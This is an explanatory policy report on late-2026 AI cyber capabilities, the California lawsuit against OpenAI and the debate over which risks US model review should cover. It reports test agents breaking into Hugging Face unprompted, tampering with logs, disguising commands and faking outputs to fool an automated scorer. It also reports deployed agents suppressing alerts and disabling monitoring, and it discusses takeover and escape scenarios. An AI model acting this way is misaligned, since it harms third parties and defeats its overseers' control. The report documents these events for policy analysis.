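California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and misleading people about how safely it worked. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of those incidents public.

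Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of related profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. For a company of OpenAI's size, the orders would probably matter more than the penalties. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major lab had identified. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, which supports OpenAI's reply but does not answer the allegation that it misled the public.

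### Why a cyber test became evidence about loss of control

The incident showed how OpenAI's models tended to behave, although the company had set out to measure their capabilities. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the episode counts as a loss of control. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, according to the complaint.

Woodward and Rogoyski object to saying the models went "rogue". In their view, the models followed OpenAI's instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and OpenAI had not reliably enforced any boundaries. They blame the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test.

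They are right about who was responsible, but their account doesn't explain why the agents tampered with logs and disguised commands, which an instruction to solve a hacking task does not call for. Agents deliberately faked command outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts, although the fakes the investigators saw were trials and easy to notice. OpenAI itself concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

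The transcripts show a large group of agents pursuing an assigned goal so persistently that they damaged a third party. The evidence doesn't show them planning to escape human control in general. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and they aimed most of their deception at the automatic scorer.

It is less clear how such agents would behave outside a test. These agents knew they were being tested, and they misbehaved in order to pass rather than behaving better than usual. An agent doing a customer's work has no scorer to trick, but it may have other obstacles to get around. In October, according to Bonta, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

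OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but the agreed scope covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so the investigators did not check how far the break-in went or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. Soon after OpenAI first disclosed the break-in, METR had called on companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations, according to The Decoder. The aim would be to find out how training and deployment produced the motives behind the misbehaviour.

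### Kimi K3

On 16 July, five days before OpenAI's disclosure, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. The company promised to publish all of them by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's cyber capabilities, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise.

The institutes used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can exploit 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The benchmark's most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The other test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, matches the description of "The Last Ones".

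| Result | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| V8 vulnerabilities that led to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the 32-step network | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench overall, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. Its average on the network was close to the 16 steps of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released five months earlier. A single success in ten runs is weak evidence of reliability, because it is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. But no model had completed "The Last Ones" before April, so an open-weight model did so only about three months after the first closed one.

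This is slightly faster than UK AISI's general estimate. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests, down from six to ten months in 2025. AISI cautioned that the estimate could not show whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 partly matched those jumps because it could finish the network attack, but it was far behind on V8.

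Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so the table compares the models' abilities rather than the products ordinary users receive. For an attacker who cannot get around a closed model's filters, the practical gap is smaller than the one in the table.

A government or developer can restrict a closed model after release because the model runs on the developer's servers. When the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable in June, Anthropic could withdraw it from everyone. Once Moonshot publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and the company cannot cut off access. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. A review before release could at most persuade the developer not to publish. The hardware needed to run 2.8 trillion parameters limits who can use Kimi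 K3 privately, but attackers could rent access from a careless hosting company.

### Zero Energy

AISI announced on 1 December that two models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. The range simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. It had stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ranges and, unlike them, no deliberately planted route for an attacker, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

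The results in Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, were as follows:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The "five hours" in many headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of reliability on this network, but they are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

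The models' methods surprised AISI as much as their scores did. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the test does not show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause damage on a live network, because Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team watching for and responding to intruders. The paper also notes that the range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

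A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no login details, but they effectively started where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The test is therefore better evidence about moving through a secured network than about breaking into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

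AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a ChatGPT user could do. It kept internet access off throughout, a sensible precaution after July. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that solves a test every time may be able to do much more.

### The "Critical" rating

Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. In the GPT-6.2 system card, published on 17 November, it stated that both GPT-6.2 models met that threshold. OpenAI released Astra with tighter cyber safeguards and reserved a more permissive version for approved security specialists, whose use it monitors.

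AISI said that its results supported the rating for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second route to that rating, a new kind of attack carried out from start to finish against a hardened target. The models met most of that description, but they started with extra access, so it is less certain that they carried out the attack from start to finish. Some people may also not consider a network without defenders "hardened".

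Irregular got a different result when it tested GPT-6 Astra. The model found and exploited serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets but did not successfully attack any fully hardened ones. The findings don't necessarily conflict, because Irregular and AISI tested different targets and have no common standard for "hardened". Irregular's scores also suggest that evading detection may be the next obstacle. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, almost unchanged from Sol's 51%. Zero Energy measured vulnerability research and exploitation but did not measure evasion.

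### The British response

The NCSC, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency warned that the result did not prove that AI could "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But it considered it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that did not meet its security standards. It expected such attacks to be detectable, though detection helps only if someone responds in time.

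The NCSC told organisations to take whatever they could off the internet and to patch what remained within hours instead of days. It said any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. It expected open-weight models to reach comparable abilities during 2027. If AISI's figure of a four-to-seven-month lag holds, these models would match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June.

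### The dispute over cryptography research

A second disagreement in December concerned encryption, which protects messages, payments and passwords. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The NSA denied that it was slowing AI.

The two companies had told the government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. In their joint statement on 5 December, they announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

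The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The case for caution is stronger here than for ordinary software flaws, because replacing a widely used encryption method means changing many products at once rather than patching one program. The NSA is an awkward coordinator because it both breaks other countries' encryption and protects American systems.

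### AI-enabled attacks in 2026

None of these tests measured how often attackers use AI or how much damage they do with it. For most of 2026, public evidence of harm lagged well behind test scores. In September, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws software makers were fixing, but the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

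Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attackers had taken programs for running AI agents, designed for authorised security testing, and combined them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Attackers reportedly used Artex, the most prominent of these programs, to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

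The NCSC found that the agents worked faster than human attackers, searched exhaustively and cost little to run. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness and were easy to detect, and standard security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

AI-assisted attacks can also rise without an increase in total attacks, if criminals who used to work by hand switch to agents. The accounts of the NCSC's announcement give no totals, so they don't show how much of the activity was additional.

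As in the tests, agents in the attacks were now doing work that used to need a skilled person. But the attacks looked little like the original research that AISI saw on Zero Energy. Attackers don't need an expensive new method when a forgotten password still works. Even the AI companies' own models mostly used basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, when they got into real systems during tests that summer. Frontier test results may therefore be a better guide to what attackers could do once such models become cheap than to the attacks happening at the time.

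### Is the alarm overstated?

Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne takes the summer's incidents seriously, but he said in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) that people were using cybersecurity as an "excuse" for arguments about AI doom. He thinks the claim that AI will hack everything, then control everything, then kill everyone leaves out the reasoning that connects these steps.

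In an essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because it did not explain how the attack would work, how the botnet would survive or how it would escape law enforcement.

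Matt Tait, a former GCHQ specialist, rejected the idea that a frontier model could escape by copying itself across the internet, because the most capable models need what are in effect supercomputers, which exist almost only in data centres. This is a strong argument against that scenario, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to copy themselves elsewhere. They did the damage as part of a test that OpenAI was running.

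Matt Hartman, formerly of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, argued that companies could manage such agents with familiar measures. They could monitor what agents do, limit their permissions and look for unusual behaviour, though this would somewhat reduce speed and capability.

The NCSC largely agrees with the sceptics about the remedy, saying that AI does not make established controls obsolete. It disagrees with them about how many organisations will apply those controls in time. Horne warned about weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for years because attackers seldom found them, and that AI can now find at scale.

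Zero Energy is the best evidence that good practice may not be enough, since AISI's network followed many standard precautions and the Astra models still compromised it in every completed run. But the network lacked one of the most important precautions, a team that watches for intrusions and responds to them, so the sceptics can reasonably say that AISI tested only part of a standard defence. Hugging Face's monitoring caught the intrusion there, although the agents still got into 41 servers. Until AISI or someone else repeats the test with capable defenders, neither side can say how much difference such defenders make.

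### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

A model that finds flaws can help the people who fix them, as Claude's work on Firefox had already shown on a small scale. Software makers have some advantages over attackers because they own the code, can search it before release, and can issue one patch that removes a flaw for every customer who installs it. By November, major suppliers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month.

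That advantage depends on customers installing the patch, and attackers can study the same patch to find the flaw. If attackers need 20 days to turn a published patch into a working exploit, a company that installs patches after 15 days is safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the same company is exposed for 14 days. This is why the NCSC now asks for patching within hours. It is also why the gains are likely to go first to large software makers and well-run companies, while organisations with old or unsupported systems fall behind.

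Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gave a broader reason to expect attackers to gain more for now. An exploit either works or doesn't, and automated tools do well with such a clear signal. Defenders often have no comparable signal to give a system when it succeeds. They also work on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption they are trying to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it, which slows defence.

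Chismon's argument applies best when defenders are responding to an attack in progress. Defenders who look for flaws before release get nearly as clear a signal as attackers do, because they can check whether an exploit works on a test copy.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the July attack with Claude Opus and Fable, the models' filters blocked the requests because the logs contained live attack commands, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The team instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own hardware. Trusted-access programmes such as OpenAI's are meant to solve this, but they help only organisations that joined in advance.

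## The dispute over risks that receive less government attention

Executive Order 14409 defines covered frontier models based only on their cyber capability. Critics worry about a model that stays below the cyber threshold but could help someone make a pathogen or take over much of the work of developing more powerful AI. Officials would have no reason under the order to ask for that model before its release.

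A developer could still offer the same model to CAISI, whose remit includes biological and chemical weapons. The worry is therefore about how the government picks models for its new review, not about every test it runs.

### A model strong in biology and weak at hacking

Suppose a company trains a model for drug discovery, mostly on scientific papers, genetic sequences and laboratory records. The model is better than most virologists at working out why a virus culture failed and suggesting a fix. Its coding ability is ordinary, and it finds simple flaws on the classified cyber benchmark but can't link them into an attack.

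The company asks the government whether the model is covered, and the government says it is not. Officials then get no 30-day access and no say in choosing the first users, and the company can start selling the model the same day. If the company has an agreement with CAISI, staff there may notice the problem. A small company without an agreement does not have to show the model to anyone.

ChatGPT agent had roughly this profile in July 2025, when OpenAI rated it "High" for biological and chemical risk but not for cyber. A cyber-only review with the same threshold would not have covered anything OpenAI released before February 2026. The NSA's threshold is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it is stricter or looser than OpenAI's.

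A cyber test would often catch a model that is strong in biology, because models tend to improve at many things together. Suppose biology and cyber scores each follow a bell curve across a large set of models, and officials want to see the top tenth in biology. The table gives the share of that tenth that a cyber test would catch.

| Correlation between the two scores | Cyber threshold covers the top 10% of models | Cyber threshold covers the top 30% |
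|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 65% |
| 0.9 | 69% | 98% |

Even with a very strong correlation, a strict cyber threshold misses nearly a third of these models. A looser threshold catches almost all of them but gives officials three times as many models to review. These numbers are illustrative, since real scores don't follow neat bell curves and the true correlation is uncertain.

Developers can also weaken the correlation by leaving out cyber training, as Anthropic partly did with Claude Opus 5. A company could do so for good reasons and end up outside the review. Specialised tools for designing proteins may have no hacking ability. Biden's order covered some of these tools by setting a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but Trump's order has no equivalent.

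A model that could do most AI research would probably also cross the cyber threshold, because that research consists largely of writing and debugging code. The bigger gap is models that companies never release. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out that companies use their most capable models internally first and may keep some there, partly to speed up their own research. The government's 30-day period depends on the date a company gives a model to trusted partners, and a model that stays inside the company has no such date. O'Brien wants the NSA to include internal models in its benchmarking. The July break-in at Hugging Face later strengthened his case, because an unreleased OpenAI prototype carried out most of it.

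### The IAPS proposal

O'Brien's comments appear in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O'Brien), which the institute published the day Trump signed the order. The institute welcomed the order overall. Its researcher Theo Bearman called the focus on cyber "understandable", but wanted officials to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and the ability to speed up AI research, when deciding which models to cover. Otherwise, he argued, the government could miss other dangers until they materialised.

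Bearman's argument holds if biological risk might become serious and looking for it early takes few resources, even if biology is no more dangerous than hacking. The second condition is the weaker one because the order gives the NSA the main technical role. The agency is not an obvious place to test models' knowledge of biological viruses, and adding biology to the definition would not provide anyone to run those tests.

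Several of the institute's other proposals address this shortage. Bearman wants qualified outside evaluators to have access to models, because government staff may not keep up with the number of releases. He also wants the final framework to specify how companies should act on the findings before they pass a model on. O'Brien proposes a reserve of experts with existing security clearances whom the government could call in during an emergency, including one involving biosecurity or loss of control.

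### SecureBio's "Bio Mythos"

In August, SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biosecurity tests for AI, warned more urgently of a "Bio Mythos" moment, in which a new model turns out to have dangerous biological capabilities and the government has no process for dealing with it.

Its evidence that such a moment is approaching is the Bio Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on several tests into one score. The tests cover skills such as troubleshooting laboratory work and writing code to run laboratory machines. Scores have risen clearly over successive generations of models. Some newer models score below older ones from the same family because they refuse risky questions, which lowers their scores. The index therefore measures both ability and caution, and it may understate what a model could do without its safeguards.

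A rising index does not show how much more dangerous the model makes its user. One reader asked SecureBio how an evaluator could prove that a higher-scoring model makes a non-expert more capable in a real laboratory, and not just better at structured tests. The question is reasonable because, in trials so far, AI gave novices clear help on computer-based problems but not in the laboratory.

SecureBio also claims that improvising would be far worse in biology than it was in cyber. It describes the restriction of Claude Fable in June as a warning. Officials passed on their concerns through informal channels, and the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model. The department later lifted the restriction but kept the right to impose it again. In biology, officials would have less reliable evidence for such a decision, and a mistake could do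 much more harm because a pathogen spreads by itself.

Those features make it less clear what a short review would achieve, because defenders could not prepare a vaccine in 30 days. A biological review would have to serve another purpose, such as checking that filters work and deciding who may use the model without them. SecureBio has proposed something similar, a national standard under which unverified users would not get advanced biological capabilities by default.

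It also proposes that the government require an independent biological evaluation of any model it buys or deploys, and protect developers from some legal liability if they submit models for testing and fix the problems found. Evaluators would agree on standard tests so that scores can be compared across models. SecureBio would probably benefit if governments required tests like its own, although that doesn't make the proposals wrong.

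One of those tests shows a limit of reviews that end at release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a set of 542 prompts, written by specialists, that checks whether models refuse hazardous biology questions and answer harmless ones. Results for most models barely changed between 6 October and 5 November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57%. This looks like an improvement for scientists, but a report written at launch would no longer accurately describe the model they were using.

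Adding biology to the order would also require a threshold, and SecureBio thinks biological danger is more likely to emerge gradually than at a single clear threshold. Officials could avoid inventing a new one by covering any model that its developer rates as dangerous in biology, which would have immediately included ChatGPT agent. But a company could then escape review by giving its model a lower rating.

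### Who else wants wider tests

Most of those who specifically want biology or AI research to count are researchers at think tanks and non-profits. Some prominent figures take a similar position, though not all of them are asking for the same thing.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in a June essay that after the cyber risks of Mythos-class models, "biological risks may soon follow", and that serious risks from AI autonomy might not be far behind. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay and called for mandatory safety tests before wide deployment. This goes further than IAPS, which would keep the order's voluntary framework. Anthropic had just seen how much attention a dangerous model attracts, so Amodei's warning is better evidence of what the company expects than of how soon it will happen.

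Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that almost every AI leader its journalists ask in private says their greatest worry is a deadly pathogen. In June, Amodei and the heads of AI at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter calling for more safeguards against AI-derived biological weapons. Axios calls the scenario plausible but not likely.

The same article cites a survey in which 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 12%, even with efforts to reduce the risk. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. A cyberattack could meet the damage threshold without killing anyone, so the figure is not evidence that researchers rank biology above hacking.

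Some of the critics are former officials. Raj Panjabi, formerly the White House's top biosecurity official, wants to go beyond voluntary safeguards and set clear triggers for action before a crisis (Panjabi, 2026, *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*). Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, Biden's homeland security adviser, led a Harvard project whose report, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), treats general-purpose models and specialised biological tools as separate problems. Bill Gates said in September that AI had crossed danger thresholds in both biology and cyber early in the year (Constantin, 2026, *'The most dangerous thing'*), which is a stronger claim than either the tests or the companies' own assessments clearly support.

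Inside the administration, Michael Kratsios matters most to this dispute because, as the president's science and technology adviser, he is one of the people the order has the NSA director consult on the threshold. Y Combinator (2026), the start-up investor, posted an interview with him on 18 August that included a segment on which AI risks are overblown. Two summaries, MindStudio's *The White House's Real AI Fears* and Summify's *Michael Kratsios*, agree that he named cyber and biology as the two main risks, thought earlier alarm about biology was exaggerated, and still wanted the government to build the means to test for biological risks. He gave no sign that biology should bring a model under the order now.

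In Congress, the requests are broader and less specific. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Republican Mike Rounds wrote to the administration asking that NIST's testing centre, which they call by the new name CAISSI, and the Energy Department's laboratories have the capacity to test models for "serious national security risks" (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). The senators' examples were models escaping test environments, evading monitoring and finding software flaws, though the phrase could easily include biological weapons, and the laboratories have relevant staff.

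*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, proposes that health, defence and intelligence agencies work with NIST and the national laboratories to set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and publish them within six months. The levels would be modelled on the government's existing classifications for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, where a higher hazard level requires stricter safeguards.

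### A count of public evaluations

If governments were neglecting other dangers, their published evaluations might show it. Among eight of the best-known publications from AISI and its American counterpart, the earlier ones differ sharply from the later ones.

| Publications | Cyber | Biology or chemistry | Autonomy or AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four from 2024 and 2025 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Four from 2026 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

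The earlier group consists of AISI's first results, the two joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and AISI's trends report. The later group covers Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and the two Astra models.

This sample is small and unrepresentative. The 2026 publications became well known because their cyber results were striking, so selecting well-known publications favours cyber. Testers also have more reason to keep biological findings private, and the count leaves out classified and unpublished work. The count shows only that the public now sees far more government evidence about hacking than about biology. It doesn't show that officials have stopped testing for other risks.

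### Regimes that cover more dangers

The order is narrower than most comparable arrangements, including CAISI's own remit.

| Arrangement | Dangers it specifies | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber | Voluntary access before release to trusted partners |
| CAISI's remit | Cyber, biosecurity, chemical weapons | Voluntary testing agreements |
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | Risk assessment, safeguards and a report to regulators |
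| OpenAI's framework | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Safeguards once a model reaches a set level |
| Google DeepMind's framework | CBRN, cyber, machine-learning research, deceptive alignment | Safeguards once a model reaches a set level |

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from July 2025, is the most useful comparison because it also starts by selecting models. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the EU's AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model has to examine all four dangers, regardless of how the model performs on any one of them. The drug-discovery model in the example above would therefore need a biological assessment only if it was large enough.

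Signing the Code is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the AI Act are binding. The developer carries out or commissions its own assessment and reports to the EU's AI Office. The American order is stronger on this point, because government specialists may examine the model themselves.

Kratsios objects to fixed computing thresholds, which he thinks go out of date within months. According to MindStudio, he also criticised the AI Act as a law that predates ChatGPT. The European Commission proposed it before ChatGPT, but legislators added rules for general-purpose models before adopting it in 2024. His objection to computing thresholds is stronger, because developers now get more capability from the same amount of computing. That objection doesn't apply to listing more dangers, though, because officials could keep the order's capability threshold and add a second one for biology without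 counting operations.

Company frameworks show that developers already look for these dangers. If a model falls outside the order, its developer would usually still test it for biological risks. This testing offers protection, but a developer can revise its own policy, and a small company may not have one.

### The case for starting with cyber

Officials faced a demonstrated cyber problem. Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, told the podcast Law Disrupted that Anthropic had approached the administration to say it had a model with advanced hacking abilities. Since then, AI agents have broken into Hugging Face, and the British authorities have reported a marked rise in attacks that use AI.

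Nothing comparable has happened in biology. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports the closest cases: in September, Anthropic disclosed five in which people sought Claude's help to enhance a pathogen or toxin and concealed which country they were in. These were requests for help, not attacks. People also hide their location to use a service that is unavailable where they live, so the concealment alone is weak evidence of what these users intended.

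Kratsios infers too much from the lack of an attack. According to MindStudio, he noted that people had been warning about AI-enabled biological weapons since about 2021 and that no incident had occurred. But if the chance of such an attack were 5% a year, there would still be a 77% chance of five years without one. The models of 2021 were also far weaker than today's. The lack of an attack so far is therefore poor evidence about the next few years, although it is good evidence against the claim that an attack was imminent in 2021.

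Scientists also disagree about the size of the danger. Jason Kaelber, a virologist at Rutgers University, thinks that AI-designed viruses are a real threat but not a threat to civilisation, and that much of the safety debate focuses on the wrong targets (Kaelber and Wiley, 2026, *The Real Risk of AI-Designed Viruses*). If he is right, reviewing general-purpose models may not be the best use of biosecurity effort.

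Another reply is that a narrow start builds institutions that can take on more risks later. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) expects that similar mechanisms could emerge for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats as models develop. Brianna Rosen of IAPS also sees the order as laying institutional foundations. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues more generally that governments should adopt safeguards that already have wide support, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as capabilities grow.

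The American record gives this reply mixed support. Trump revoked Biden's broader order, and CAISI's founding mandate left out nuclear weapons and loss of control. A new administration or a change of priorities can narrow a programme as easily as widen it, and the order itself specifies no event or date that would prompt officials to reconsider its scope. Panjabi's triggers would fill that gap if officials agreed on them in advance.

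The NSA may also be the wrong agency to set thresholds for other risks. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA director both sets the cyber threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, and that cleared officials keep the final decision. If the NSA simply added a biological threshold, the same weakness would remain, and it would probably be worse because the agency knows less about biology.

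The government's 30-day window is also too short for laboratory trials, so a biological review would have to rely on computer-based tests and expert opinion. These could at least identify models that deserve stronger safeguards or longer study, and existing tests are good enough for that purpose.

These replies explain why officials began with cyber, as IAPS accepts. They are less convincing as reasons to leave out a model that its own developer has already judged potentially dangerous in biology, because the government would not need a new test to know that it should examine the model.

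### Everyday harms

Other critics think that attention to catastrophic risks of any kind crowds out attention to harms that are already common. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which drew on workshops with more than 300 people, notes that civil society groups often concentrate on accountability, civil rights and effects on jobs. It also describes people who see AI as an overhyped "mirage" and worry about fraud, premature use of unreliable systems and distracted policymakers.

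Critics who say governments neglect some AI risks can point to a change in which risks government institutions address. The White House's 2023 commitments included bias and discrimination. In 2025 the British government told AISI not to work on bias, and the 2026 order mentions neither bias nor discrimination.

The claim that governments neglect these risks applies mostly to the federal government. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that state legislatures have concentrated on chatbots and automated decision-making. People using a companion chatbot or applying for a job may therefore have more legal protection in some states than anyone has against a model with dangerous biological capabilities.

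Adding everyday harms to the order's list would not help much. Testing a model alone can reveal that it tends to favour one group of job applicants, but the damage depends on which employers use it, for which decisions, and whether rejected applicants can appeal. The Federation of American Scientists therefore recommends governing how institutions use AI as well as the models themselves. Critics of the order who are concerned about biological risks want broader criteria for the same review, but addressing discrimination or effects on jobs requires different laws.

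### How far the framework had widened by December 2026

By 6 December, officials had announced no other danger that would bring a model under the order. They could have widened the unpublished framework privately, and people who attended the August briefings described it as covering "national security risks". But on 3 August, a White House official more specifically described voluntary cybersecurity tests that measure hacking capabilities (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

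The accord that Trump signed with six companies on 29 September goes somewhat beyond cyber misuse. Duball reports that the companies are to adopt controls that monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models. Alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, is directly relevant to loss of control. "Capabilities" could cover biological weapons, but only if a company or its auditor interprets it that way.

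The accord is voluntary. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, notes in *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Council on Foreign Relations) that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. They use the firmer "will" only for a promise to meet regularly about standards. He compares the accord to the commitments Biden secured in 2023, which were also voluntary but more detailed.

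The administration's AI task force adopted a charter in October (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and agreed deadlines with the companies in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date.

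The deadlines do not include a date for the auditors to finish, and they do not mention biological tests. The companies' roadmaps will give the public its first chance to see whether any company has included biology in the controls that auditors will check.
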